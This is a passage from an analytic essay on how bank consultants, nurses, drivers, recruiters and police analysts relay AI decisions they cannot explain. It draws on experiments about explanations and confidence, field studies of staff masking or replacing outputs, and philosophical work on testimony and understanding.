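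A bolder claim, that people become more moderate about political policies after trying to explain how those policies would work, has replicated poorly. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (Crawford and Ruscio, 2021) tested it on samples of 306, 405 and 343 people and found none of the key effects. FORRT's record of replications lists a second failure, from 2023, in its entry *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*. These results do not rule out the illusion itself, because they concern what people do after losing it. Still, they are a reason to doubt that a clerk who discovers the limits of their knowledge will automatically speak differently at the counter.

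People also seem to feel that they understand something better when they know that others understand it. Sloman and Rabb (2016), in *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*, told volunteers about invented natural phenomena, such as a glowing rock or a weather system with helium rain. Some read that scientists understood the phenomenon, and others read that scientists did not yet understand it. Nobody received any explanation, yet the first group rated their own understanding higher. The effect disappeared when volunteers read that the scientists were keeping their explanation secret, so that the volunteers could not have obtained it.

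The first of the four experiments had 69 participants. Brown University (2016) describes the effect as small but consistent, and reports that most volunteers still felt they did not fully understand. Fullerton, Sloman and Chan, in *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*, found the effect in China too. An effect this size won't make a puzzled loan consultant confident. It might make staff slightly more certain than they should be if they believe, often wrongly, that the developers know exactly why the tool refused somebody and are easy to reach.

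### What an explanation on the screen does to confidence

Developers add explanations to AI systems partly so that users can tell when to trust a result. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) tested whether explanations help them do so. In the larger experiment, 623 members of the public each judged whether the moles in 12 photographs were harmless or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. They judged each photograph with and without help from an AI system that got two of the 12 wrong.

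Everyone saw the system's prediction and how confident it was. Some people also saw a heat map, similar photographs or a paragraph of reasons from a language model. The table gives the change in their accuracy, in percentage points.

| Explanation | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
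| Paragraph of text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The paragraph did the most good when the system was right and the most harm when it was wrong. It comes out ahead overall because the system was right five times as often as it was wrong: (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) ÷ 12 = 7.65. Had the system been right only half the time, and had people reacted in the same way, the paragraph would have cost them nearly 4 points and the bare prediction 3. (The overall differences between the explanations were small enough to be chance. The extra harm from a paragraph when the system was wrong was statistically significant.)

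With the AI's help, accuracy across the whole group rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, while confidence rose by only about 1.5%. But in the cases people got wrong, the AI's explanations weakened the link between how sure they were and how often they were right. According to Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, the language model's explanations made people more confident about their wrong answers, and vague or generic explanations convinced them more.

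The paragraphs rarely contained invented details. In one case the system misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as a melanoma, and the text mentioned that the mole's two halves had different shapes. That is a real warning sign, and anyone looking at the photograph could partly see it. Xu and colleagues suggest that such a sentence changes how people see the picture, so that they find the feature they have read about.

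Wording can have a similar effect without a picture. Psychologists have found that people are often more satisfied with an explanation that contains jargon, especially when it is otherwise poor or circular. The extra length doesn't account for this. Even a made-up technical term can have this effect. "Unstable financial situation" is hardly jargon, but it may satisfy people in the same way, by naming the refusal without saying what caused it.

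Fluent explanations also seem to make people overestimate how well they could explain something to somebody else. *Overconfidence without Understanding*, an experiment with 102 university students, found that explanations from a chatbot increase the illusion of explanatory depth. *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI* (Aslanov, 2025) reports the same for ChatGPT, measuring the illusion as the gap between how well people say they can explain something and how they rate the explanation they then produce. This is the closest to the intermediary's task of all the research on AI and confidence described here, because the participants had to put what they had read into their own words.

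### Whether expertise protects

Xu and colleagues also asked 153 primary care doctors to identify skin diseases in photographs, from a much wider range of conditions. Wrong AI predictions barely affected the doctors' accuracy, and the researchers conclude that the doctors relied on their training. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the doctors' first answer without AI was right only 11.5% of the time, so they had very little accuracy to lose. A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is more persuasive. After adjustment for other differences, the share who were right only when the AI was right was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among doctors.

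The doctors' confidence did not rise in line with their accuracy. The bare prediction raised their accuracy most, by about 26 percentage points, but did not make them significantly more confident. Their confidence did rise, by roughly 3%, with the paragraph, which improved accuracy least, by about 18 points. Even so, doctors who read the paragraphs matched their confidence to their accuracy better than unaided doctors did, with a correlation of 0.49 against 0.08.

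In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, explanations raised dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the system compared with AI that gave no explanations, but did not make their diagnoses significantly more accurate. Later work with dermatologists found a 2.8 percentage point gain in accuracy.

A 2023 experiment had already shown that clinicians can miss a model's fault even when the explanation displays it. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients from case notes and chest X-rays. A reasonably good model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when a heat map explained its prediction. The researchers then introduced deliberately biased models, such as one that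 predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points, and heat maps that highlighted bone density instead of the lungs did not help the clinicians recover the lost accuracy.

A loan consultant knows lending much as these doctors know medicine, but the doctors could look at the photograph and form their own view, while the consultant usually sees the tool's result first. The order seems to matter even for experts. In Xu and colleagues' study, the share of doctors who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher if they saw the paragraph before making their own diagnosis.

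### How certainty sounds to the person on the other side

Recipients usually can't check what a clerk or nurse tells them, so they judge the speaker. They commonly treat how sure somebody sounds as a sign of how much that person knows, a shortcut psychologists call the *confidence heuristic*. This works reasonably well when people hedge about things they don't know. It would have misled clients of the HIV counsellors, who hedged about how common the virus was but sounded surest about what a positive result meant, the answer that could do the most harm.

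The client in both HIV studies was a trained researcher who knew the answers, so neither study measured what an ordinary client would have believed, but both show what happens when a client presses. In the first study, three counsellors who had ruled out false positives became less sure when he asked again, and a doctor who had called infection "completely certain" lowered this to "at least in the upper 90s". But in the pilot sessions, counsellors grew annoyed if he asked for clarification more than twice, so the researchers limited him to two follow-up questions. Somebody waiting for a test result, or hoping that the bank will reconsider, has more reason than a researcher to stop after one question.

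Staff who relay genomic test results are closer to the AI case, because the laboratory sends them a score they did not calculate. *Talking about risk in the context of genomic tests (TARGET)* studied 65 clinicians who discuss such scores with breast cancer patients. Only 58% could say how many of 10,000 people would catch an infection if each had a 0.0005 chance (the answer is five). Clinicians who disliked uncertainty felt less confident than others about explaining intermediate scores, but more confident about high ones. Their confidence therefore depended partly on temperament and on how clear-cut the score looked. The clinicians rated their own confidence, so the study can't show whether patients heard the difference.

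There is no equivalent evidence for AI results. The skin and X-ray experiments tested people who used the system's output to make their own decisions, not people who had to explain it to a patient. To find out whether explanations make intermediaries sound too certain, researchers would have to give staff the same result with and without a paragraph of reasons, have them explain it to someone it affects, and then ask that person how likely the result is to be right. They would also need to include cases in which the system was wrong, since those were the cases in which the paragraphs did harm.

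Even counsellors whose job was to explain a test rarely admitted ignorance. In the second HIV study, one of the 32 said she did not know how often the test was wrong, and another said she could not answer the question about a positive result. In these two cases, the client at least knew he would have to ask somebody else.

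## What staff say when they cannot explain a machine's decision

A loan consultant who has to pass on a refusal that makes no sense has roughly four options. They can repeat the output, replace it with their own reason, admit they don't know, or learn enough about the system to give a better answer. Field researchers have found staff doing all four, and several groups changed their approach over the years.

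### Hiding the page at a German bank

Mayer and colleagues observed the German bank for about 31 days and had interviews and conversations with 55 loan consultants and 15 customers. Before the AI tool arrived in 2017, the consultants made the loan decisions themselves, within some fixed rules, and could approve a borderline customer at a higher interest rate. They explained refusals with charts, calculations or plain warnings. One used to tell customers that a loan they couldn't afford would lead to a downward spiral of debt.

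The consultants continued to explain refusals this way after the tool took over, although their reasoning no longer determined the outcome. They kept the tool's page of bullet points to themselves and gave their own reasons. If the page listed the customer's income as too low but the consultant could see it was above average, the consultant would blame something more familiar, such as a new income threshold or a bad credit history. "How should the customer know?" asked one consultant, who found it convenient to say that inflation or the currency market had led to new thresholds.

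Masking can hide a mistake that the reason on the page would have exposed. If the tool refuses a high earner for low income, the consultant who entered the income may have mistyped it. Reading the reason aloud might have caught the error. If the consultant invents a threshold instead, neither of them has cause to check, and the customer is left waiting for the bank to lower a threshold that doesn't exist.

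The consultants were also protecting themselves. Customers had always treated them as the experts, and the consultants feared that people who saw how little they now did would apply online instead. One spoke of "rationalizing myself out of the equation".

Customers were often puzzled by what consultants told them but rarely objected. In one conversation the researchers observed, a consultant looked at the screen and blamed a problematic credit history. The customer replied that he had no outstanding debts. The consultant insisted that there must be a negative entry he didn't know about, and the customer gave up with "Mhm, okay, weird". Mayer and colleagues don't report what was on the screen, so the consultant's reason may have come from the tool. A second customer told a consultant, "I guess you know best", and a third considered trying a competitor.

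The consultants faced so little criticism that they saw no need to change, and most were still masking when the study ended in 2025. By then a manager at the bank was worried that customers would see no value in branches and personal advice if technology did everything. Mayer and colleagues take this as a sign that masking can backfire. They may be right, but the manager was worried about automation in general, which would have threatened the branches however the consultants explained its decisions.

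### Answering for somebody else's decision

A US banker in the same position told Lee and colleagues that customers are "not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me". Lee and colleagues call it *accountability-authority asymmetry* when the system decides but the worker has to answer for the decision.

Staff can be held accountable for a machine's decision without being formally blamed for it. At Shucle, the South Korean ride-pooling service, passengers rate each trip and the ratings count towards the driver's evaluation, so drivers can be marked down for a detour that the software chose. Sohn and colleagues stress that this happens even when the software works as intended. It plans for all the passengers together, and a route that is efficient overall can still make one of them late.

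The 16 drivers in the study had little training in how the software decides. But passengers could come to distrust a driver who gave a weak explanation or none, so the drivers improvised. One told passengers that routes get adjusted because the service pools several riders. This is safer than another driver's claim that the route was the most efficient one overall, because it is true whatever caused the detour. But it tells passengers very little, since it would be just as true of a detour the software should never have made.

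Besides explaining decisions, drivers had to manage passengers' reactions. One started watching the passenger in the mirror as soon as a detour appeared on the screen. Another apologised for delays "like I'm the one who's late", fearing that the passenger would delete the app. Drivers also took shortcuts or let people out near the official stop, and one admitted to speeding to make up time. They could soften a decision they couldn't explain, which a loan consultant can't do with a refusal. The company learns little from these efforts, because its logs may record that a driver left the planned route but not that a passenger was about to miss an appointment.

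The mismatch explains why staff feel they have to say something, but not what they say. The US bankers were in much the same position as the German consultants and described a different response.

### Admitting ignorance

None of the five bankers in Lee and colleagues' study reported making up reasons. The loan officer whose two similar clients got different results told one of them, in effect, "I don't know". The same officer was supposed to educate clients about credit, which was hard with a system that might say only "no" or "refer with caution". Another banker wanted to know which "levers" to pull to get a refused application approved. (In a separate part of the study, the bankers designed explanations meant for customers.)

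The difference may come from the information each group had. A German consultant had a page of reasons to hide, while some of the US bankers had little more than a verdict. It may also come from the research methods. Mayer and colleagues watched consultants at work over several years, while Lee and colleagues interviewed each banker for about an hour and a half and did not observe them with customers. People are probably more willing to tell a researcher that they apologized than that they made up a reason, although some of the German consultants were remarkably frank. Five interviews are too few to show that US bankers invent fewer reasons.

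Nurses at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina also had to admit they couldn't explain a result, but to doctors rather than patients. The hospital uses Sepsis Watch, a deep learning system that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a deadly complication of infection that is treatable but hard to diagnose. According to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Sepsis Watch*, from November 2018 specialist nurses reviewed emergency department patients who met the criteria for sepsis or were at high risk of meeting them. A nurse passed the warning to a doctor, who decided what to do. Royer (2020), summarizing research on the system, notes that this reversed the usual hierarchy.

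Some doctors were indifferent to the warnings or suspicious of them. They would ask the nurse Dina Sarro why the system had picked out a particular patient. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," Sarro told WIRED for the article *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*.

The nurses found other ways to get the warnings taken seriously. In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins describe how the nurses managed tension with doctors and chose how to present a risk score to each one. According to Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, the nurses also timed their calls to suit doctors' schedules and moods, and drew on their own clinical knowledge. Elish and Watkins call this "repair work" because the system had disrupted relationships that somebody then had to mend. PS News (2023) reports that the two researchers studied the system for two years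 and that the power relations between doctors and nurses were a major issue.

Hearing "I don't know why" from staff is less of a problem for a doctor than for a bank customer. The system's warning is meant to prompt the doctor to examine the patient, and the doctor can do that without knowing the system's reasons. A refused customer has nothing similar to examine, but at least learns that they need to ask someone else, as the client did when two HIV counsellors admitted they didn't know.

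The team behind Sepsis Watch also relied on more than explanations. Their paper, *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019), emphasises relationships with staff and respect for clinicians' judgement over making the model interpretable. Elish also co-wrote this paper, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

### Repeating the output to people who want numbers

Mayer and colleagues also studied recruiters at a consumer goods firm with more than 200,000 employees. In 2018 the firm introduced a tool that used candidates' personality traits to predict how suitable they were. The recruiters no longer saw CVs or motivation letters and rejected candidates by clicking a "filter out" button. They still had to present the chosen candidates to the senior managers who interviewed them.

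These recruiters put the tool's scores and word clouds on their slides rather than masking them, and one introduced a candidate by saying that she had "a super good AI score". But they understood the output no better than the loan consultants understood theirs. One recruiter couldn't tell whether the traits in a word cloud were the candidate's strongest or weakest.

The recruiters showed the output because they had less of a reputation to lose than the consultants. Senior managers had long doubted that anyone in human resources could judge who would do well in sales or supply, and the recruiters' appraisals depended partly on how many of their candidates passed the interviews. A score looked harder to dismiss than a recruiter's opinion. Bank customers respected the consultants' judgement, which gave the consultants a reason to hide the tool.

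The senior managers were impressed at first, but in 2019 they began to ask what the numbers meant. One asked whether a personality score of 59 was good or bad. The recruiter said it was low, and the manager asked why. The recruiter had passed on the score accurately, but the manager still couldn't use it.

At the end of that year, the recruiters began a four-month project with the tool's developers to design a new report, which Mayer and colleagues call *calibrating*. The report describes each score in words, plots the candidate's traits against those of high- and low-performing employees, and suggests interview questions about weak traits. The recruiters wrote the descriptions and chose the comparison groups, but they presented the report as the tool's neutral output. A manager who read that a candidate was underperforming on some trait might therefore not realise that the recruiters had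 set the standard. Their choice of comparison group could affect whether a trait looked weak, just as the choice of reference applicant could make Ana's income count for or against her.

Senior managers then relied on the tool more. They asked candidates about their low scores. For example, they told one candidate that the AI had found little "openness to experience" and asked when the candidate had last left their comfort zone. One manager doubted a candidate's motivation but wanted to hire her, partly because she had the highest AI score. Managers learned from the new report what to do with a score, but the study gives no sign that they learned from it why the tool had connected a trait with good performance, or whether that connection was right.

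### Learning to read the machine

Staff at a company that develops plant varieties came closest to learning their system. Its seed sorters used to judge seeds by eye and hand and choose from about 150 sorting criteria, such as colour and shape. The company then adopted a method in which a machine images each seed with X-rays and light and sorts it immediately, so the sorters can't overrule it. They receive a report on the main features of each batch and have to explain the results to supply chain managers, who decide which buyers get which seeds.

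At first the sorters masked the output, as the loan consultants did. They looked through the rejected seeds for a visible defect and gave that as the reason. One sorter said they would mention colour or size "even if that was not the reason from the model", because otherwise the managers wouldn't know what to do with the result. The managers accepted this for a while, but then one of them complained in a team meeting that "colour" was not enough to plan where to send the seed.

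The sorters worked beside the machines every day, and some had begun to notice patterns in the images. They ran small research projects comparing the images with results in the field to see whether a pattern meant that plants would come up late or unevenly. They started showing the images to the managers at weekly meetings and asking where each batch was going, because what a flaw meant could depend on the climate there. Later they taught the managers to read the images too. Mayer and colleagues call this *enhancing*, because the sorters added new knowledge of their own to the output.

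They mainly learned how a pattern in an image relates to a plant's growth. A sorter could be right about that and wrong about why the machine rejected a seed, or the reverse. For a manager choosing between two countries, knowing about the plant's growth is probably more useful.

However, Mayer and colleagues don't report how often the sorters read the images correctly. The managers treated these readings as "proof" when a buyer complained, and sometimes refused a refund, saying the buyer had not taken good care of the seed. If the sorter had misread the image, a better-sounding explanation would have cost the buyer money.

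### Why repeated contact made a difference

| | Bank | Seed company | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of observation | about 31 | about 170 | about 180 |
| Staff in interviews and conversations | 55 | 15 | 35 |
| People receiving the explanations | 15 customers | 8 supply chain managers | 21 senior managers |
| Their view of the staff's expertise | Respected it | Respected it | Doubted it |
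| Contact with the staff | Usually one-off | Continuous | Continuous |
| First response | Hid the output | Hid the output | Displayed it |
| Later response | Still hid it | Learned to interpret it | Redesigned it |

(The figures for recruitment add up to 56 people, although the study elsewhere mentions 46 interviews and conversations.)

Mayer and colleagues conclude that respect for the staff's expertise influenced whether staff hid the output, and repeated contact influenced whether they improved their explanations. A bank customer typically applies for a loan once, or a few times over several years. If the explanation fails, the customer goes home or to another bank and the consultant never hears about it, whereas a supply chain manager who can't use an explanation will return with the next batch.

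This makes sense, but the groups differed in more than contact. The supply chain managers and senior managers worked for the same companies as the staff and could complain in a meeting, whereas bank customers felt they lacked the knowledge to argue. The managers were also not the people the decisions affected most. The study did not interview rejected job applicants, who may have had even less chance to object than refused borrowers.

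The sorters could also learn by comparing the machine's images with the plants that grew, and the recruiters had four months with the developers. A bank, by contrast, never finds out whether a customer it refused would have repaid the loan. If the same customers came back to a loan consultant every week, the consultant would hear many more complaints but might still have no way to work out what the tool's "unstable financial situation" meant.

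### How police staff replaced the system altogether

Staff can also move further away from a system's output as they keep working with it. In *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*, Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva (2022) followed the Dutch police's use of the Crime Anticipation System (CAS) for 31 months. CAS divided the country into small squares and predicted where and when burglaries and other common crimes were most likely. Intelligence officers at each police station had to turn its maps into advice for police managers. Until then, they had mostly looked things up in police databases.

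At first, the officers at the station in the study repeated the output. To list a week's predictions, an officer had to select a timeframe from a menu 168 times. The managers found the lists too long and too vague, and tended to ignore them.

The officers then tried to learn how the system worked. They asked the data scientists who had built it to show why a square turned red, and received a list of the variables that did not indicate which ones had mattered for a given square. One officer said that even a "top three" would help. The data scientists answered that it was not easy to see why the algorithm made a prediction, and they believed that its mathematics probably went beyond human reasoning.

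Their answer is surprising, because CAS used logistic regression, one of the simpler methods in machine learning. A standard logistic regression model multiplies each variable by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Apart from that last step, it works like the formula at Ana's bank. A full explanation would have been hard to read, because the model used 47 variables, many of them related to one another, but a developer could have listed the three largest contributions for any square. Waardenburg and colleagues attribute the barrier to the opacity of machine learning, but part of it looks organisational, since the data scientists worked in another building and met the intelligence officers only about twice a year.

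Without those reasons, the officers supplied their own. They searched police records, asked patrol officers about the area and added whatever seemed relevant, such as outdated locks or a nearby rehabilitation centre for ex-convicts, without knowing whether any of it had influenced the prediction. They deleted predictions that made no sense to them. The weekly list shrank from an average of 28 timeframes and 56 locations to five timeframes and two locations.

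The staff who relayed CAS's predictions also added possible suspects, because a manager had encouraged them to. The police had kept data about individuals out of CAS to prevent profiling, but that safeguard no longer protected anyone once staff added suspects to the advice they gave managers.

Eventually the officers stopped relaying the predictions. They had the local IT desk build a simple spreadsheet tool for analysing past crimes, formed their own view, and at most checked that view against CAS afterwards. They then showed the managers a single slide of advice with no source. The head of their department thought they should keep the choice of tools away from the managers, who often looked at their phones during the explanations anyway. The managers followed the advice without noticing the change, and one still credited CAS with giving direction to police work.

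In one respect this was more honest than masking at the bank. The consultants kept the machine's decision but substituted their own reasons, which could match the real ones only by luck. The intelligence officers substituted their own advice as well, and their reasons did support it. The managers were wrong only about where the advice came from. The advice may even have been better than the predictions. The officers found the crime times from their own tool "more explainable" than those from CAS, but the study doesn't report which were more accurate.

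But the change made it impossible to judge CAS by its results. The officers were already editing its predictions when the station won a national award for reducing burglaries by 47% in a year, and the managers gave the algorithm much of the credit. Nobody could tell from that figure how much of the drop was due to the algorithm and how much to the officers' edits, even leaving aside other possible causes, such as burglars turning to cybercrime.

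Like the seed sorters, the intelligence officers had regular contact with their managers and learned what the managers wanted. The police managers wanted short, concrete advice, and one request was to "give us as little as possible". The supply chain managers wanted details they could use and defend to a buyer. Contact makes staff better at giving people what they ask for, but this makes explanations more accurate only if the people hearing them care about accuracy and can notice mistakes. A borrower who has been refused a loan certainly cares about accuracy but usually can't notice mistakes in the explanation.

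### How often the reasons are false

None of these researchers measured how often an improvised reason was false. They were studying authority, working conditions and hidden labour, so they only needed to show that staff improvise. Mayer and colleagues mostly judge an explanation by whether the person hearing it understands and accepts the decision, a standard that a false reason can meet.

Some reasons were false by the speaker's own account, such as the seed sorter's remarks about colour. For others, the studies do not report enough to tell whether they were true. A driver who explains a detour by saying that another passenger has joined the ride may be right. A loan consultant who distrusts the page and blames the customer's credit history could also be right by accident, if the tool did rely on credit history and the page described its decision badly.

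The samples are also small, and most of the evidence comes from staff. Sohn and colleagues interviewed no passengers and recruited drivers partly through managers at the sites, which may have made some drivers careful about what they admitted. The police study covers only one station in detail, although Waardenburg also attended regional and national meetings where intelligence officers from other stations described similar problems.

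The bank would have been a good place to count false reasons because its tool produced a page for every refusal. A researcher could have recorded the conversations and checked how often the consultant's reason appeared on the page. To find out how often the customer heard the real reason, the researcher would also have had to check the page against the model.

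## Whether a person can pass on an explanation they do not understand

A clerk can pass on a telephone number without knowing whose it is, but there is an argument that explanations are different. Explaining something to somebody means giving them an understanding of it, and nobody can give what they don't have. On this argument, a clerk who doesn't understand why the bank refused Ana can't explain the refusal to her and can only read out what is on the screen.

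If the argument is sound, an organisation that leaves explanations to staff who do not understand the model never explains its decisions, however accurately the staff read out the reasons. Philosophers have debated both of the argument's claims, though mostly with teachers and parents in mind.

### Passing on knowledge one does not have

Some philosophers have held that a speaker's word can give a listener knowledge of even a plain fact only if the speaker knows that fact too. Carter and Nickel quote one of them, Robert Audi, in *On Testimony and Transmission*.

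Jennifer Lackey gives the best-known counterexample to the view that people can pass on only knowledge they have themselves. Stella, a schoolteacher, believes in creationism on faith. She accepts that the scientific evidence is against her and thinks a teacher should teach what the evidence supports. After consulting reliable books, she tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She doesn't believe this, so on the usual view she doesn't know it. But her pupils believe her, and it would be odd to deny that they now know it.

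Paul Faulkner replies that Stella is only passing on what biologists know. On this view, the speaker need not know the fact, but somebody earlier in the chain must. That condition is easily met in a school but may not be in a bank. It is met in Ana's case, because the developer of the formula knows why it refused her. But when two explanation methods give different reasons for the same refusal, there may be nobody in the chain who knows the reason, and then the customer can't learn it from the clerk.

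Carter and Nickel think even this requirement is too strong. They imagine three religious physicists who expect to show that a certain particle does not exist, because its existence would contradict their faith. One of them observes the particle. The other two repeat the experiment, get the same result and approve the paper for publication, though none of the three believes the particle exists. When Stella teaches the result, her students seem to learn that it exists, although nobody before them knew this. Lackey's own theory implies that the students know it because the words they heard were reliable.

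This is the more hopeful view for AI explanations, because they usually come from a program, and it is doubtful that a program knows anything. If the program reliably lists the factors that led to a decision, a customer can learn them from a clerk who reads them out. The clerk's sincerity, however, doesn't establish that the list is faithful to how the decision was made.

Audi objected to cases like Stella's because she would teach whatever the school required, true or false, which makes her word alone a poor basis for knowledge. Pupils who also have reason to think that the school teaches only truths may know what she tells them, but then they aren't relying on her word alone. Carter and Nickel designed the physicists' case partly to avoid this objection, which still applies to a bank clerk. A clerk who would read out any reason on the screen in the same tone gives the customer no evidence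 that this one is true. That evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as tests of how well the bank's explanations match its model.

According to another critic, Sebastian Kletzl, Stella is really saying "according to biologists, humans evolved from *Homo erectus*", and she knows that biologists say so. A clerk can likewise attribute an explanation to the system by saying "the system lists your overdrafts as the main reason". The clerk knows this is true, but can't vouch for the claim "we refused you because of your overdrafts".

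### Handing over understanding

Stella's case gives less support than it seems to for the view that a clerk can pass on an explanation they don't understand. She understands the theory of evolution but doesn't believe it, whereas a clerk may well believe the reason on the screen without understanding it.

Many philosophers accept that people can pass on knowledge but deny that they can pass on understanding. Boyd (2017), in *Testifying Understanding*, quotes an example from Duncan Pritchard in which a father tells his young son that faulty wiring burned their house down. The boy now knows the cause, but he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire, so he doesn't understand why the house burned down.

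The philosopher Alison Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, describes what the boy is missing as a set of abilities. Somebody who understands why a thing is so can usually:

- follow another person's explanation of it
- explain it in their own words
- work out the result from the reasons
- work out the result in a similar case from similar reasons
- give the reasons when told only the result
- give the reasons in a similar case when told only the result

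Hills compares this to knowing how to do something, which people learn by practice and can seldom pick up just from being told.

The list was written for moral questions, but it also applies to a loan refusal. Suppose Ana's clerk correctly reads out "overdrafts" and "length of employment", and she asks whether she would have got the loan with two overdrafts instead of three. She would not, because she would have scored 600 and needed 620. Working this out takes the fourth ability on the list, which the clerk doesn't have. The clerk can rephrase the reasons, but even that is risky. If the clerk changes "overdrafts" to "you owe too much", Ana gets a false reason, because the formula doesn't include debt.

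Hazlett, in *Understanding and Testimony*, thinks such abilities result from understanding and are not part of it. For example, people can predict what a new policy would do to temperatures because they understand climate change. So even if people cannot pass on the ability, they might still be able to pass on the understanding that produces it. Hazlett also doubts that abilities always take practice. The chef Jacques Pépin teaches people to judge how well done meat is by comparing it with the muscle below the thumb, and they can do it the first time they try. Sullivan, in *Understanding*, argues that these abilities are the same ones people use in ordinary knowledge, while Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, maintains that understanding why something happened takes more than knowing its cause.

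Whoever is right about abilities, some things are easy to understand. In one of Hazlett's examples, you come home and find the dog chewing a scrap of your torn pillow, and you understand at once what happened. Boyd argues that people can gain this kind of understanding directly from being told, and that how easy something is to understand depends on what the listener already knows. A baseball fan needs only a sentence to see why a pitcher deliberately let a strong hitter walk to first base. Similarly, anyone with a bank account can understand "with two fewer overdrafts, you would have got the loan".

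Boyd assumes, however, that the speaker has the understanding they pass on. Malfatti (2019), in *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?*, drops that assumption. Her example is Lilith, a science teacher who privately denies that humans are warming the planet but teaches climate science from the best reports. Lilith knows how the theory's claims fit together, can draw conclusions from them, and can use them to predict and explain changes in glaciers and sea levels. Malfatti concludes that Lilith understands the theory but not climate change itself, because she rejects the best account of it. Her pupils learn the theory from her and believe it, so they end up understanding climate change better than she does.

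Malfatti adds a case to address the possible objection that the pupils really owe their understanding to the scientists behind the reports. In it, Lilith uses the theory to work out why rats are multiplying in southern India, which no scientist has yet explained.

Malfatti's argument would apply to a clerk who had learned Ana's formula and could answer her question about two overdrafts, but who thought it foolish to penalise overdrafts. It would not apply to the German loan consultants, who knew almost nothing about their model.

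In a footnote, Malfatti mentions an easier case and sets it aside. A listener who already understands part of a subject can make progress with a single fact, even if the speaker doesn't understand it. This is probably common at a bank counter. If two of Ana's three overdrafts were the bank's mistake, she may see what went wrong as soon as she hears the number, while the clerk sees nothing odd. Carter and Nickel describe a similar case, in which an eight-year-old phones the internet provider because his father has lost his voice. The boy repeats instructions that mean nothing to him, and his father can use them to fix the connection whether philosophers call this testimony or hearsay.

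So people can sometimes give an understanding they lack, provided the listener supplies the rest. But Hazlett points out that explaining involves more than telling someone the reason. The speaker may use comparisons and analogies, and the listener may ask questions and argue back. A clerk who can only read from a screen can't do this, but can still tell Ana something true that lets her understand the refusal. The impossibility argument overlooks this because it treats explaining and giving understanding as the same thing.

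The difference matters once Ana asks something the page doesn't answer. The boy could put his father's questions to the provider, who was still on the line, but a clerk often has nobody to call. But some questions require access to the model more than an understanding of it. A clerk who could rerun Ana's application with two overdrafts would have the right answer without knowing anything about the formula.

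### Doctors who do not know how a drug works

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and researchers still can't explain why lithium steadies moods. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, uses these examples to argue that opaque decisions are already routine in medicine. Careful testing is often more reliable than theories about causes, and doctors have based treatments on theories that turned out to be wrong. London concludes that tested accuracy matters more than an explanation. *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, which argues that doctors should avoid straightforward uses of opaque AI, calls London's argument the best objection to its position.

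McCradden and Stedman (2024), in *Explaining decisions without explainability?*, say that a doctor needs to know that a drug works and is safe, in which patients, and under what conditions. They want doctors to treat AI similarly. They warn that no current method is proven to show how a model reached its prediction for a particular patient, so doctors should justify their decisions by everything they know about the patient.

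In one example, software rates two patients as equally ready to go home. One lives near the hospital and has good insurance, while the other lives in a rural area, is underinsured and is less likely to seek help if something goes wrong. A doctor has good reason to be more cautious about the second patient and can explain why without describing how the software works. A loan consultant who relays a refusal can't do the same, because the consultant didn't make the decision.

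*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* describes another objection to the comparison with drugs, which is that a drug's effects in a trial often carry over to ordinary use, whereas a model's performance can drop sharply even in another hospital in the same city. A nurse who quotes a good test result would therefore need to know whether it holds at their own hospital.

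A psychiatrist who doesn't know how lithium works can still explain why they prescribed it to a patient, because the patient has a condition that lithium has helped in trials. Staff who use an opaque model can't explain why it gave a particular result for a particular person. Suppose software turns down requests to see a specialist, and tests show that about 95 of every 100 refusals are correct. If a patient asks why it refused her, staff can use that figure to tell her that the refusal was probably correct, but not which facts counted against her or whether one of them was wrong.

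London partly answers this, as *The Deception of Certainty* recounts, by comparing opaque software to a doctor's judgements, which other people often can't inspect either. Doctors may put together a neat chain of reasons after the event, but a patient can still ask whether the doctor took an earlier operation into account, and ask them to reconsider if they didn't.

The objection is strongest when a decision allocates something scarce. *"Just" accuracy?* accepts that medicine involves much uncertainty, but argues that procedural fairness demands explainability when AI allocates medical resources. This argument seems right for refusals in general. A high accuracy rate is a good reason for a hospital to adopt the software, but someone who has lost a place because of it also needs to know whether the software handled their case properly.

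Other philosophers defend explanations that only approximate the model. According to the Hastings Center's summary of *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, such explanations can still improve users' working understanding of a system and help clinicians justify decisions they made with it. This is plausible for clinicians, who can compare a rough explanation with the patient in front of them, but a loan consultant has far less to compare it with.

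### Informed consent as a model

Medicine has long experience of giving explanations to people without expert knowledge. In *Lessons from Clinical Communications for Explainable AI*, Menon, Omar and colleagues suggest that developers and policymakers learn from informed consent when explaining AI decisions. They argue mainly that giving people reasons respects their dignity, because it recognises them as capable of thinking about their own lives, even if their only real choice is to take the system as it is or leave it. Doctors accepted this only after decades of pressure from patients and courts.

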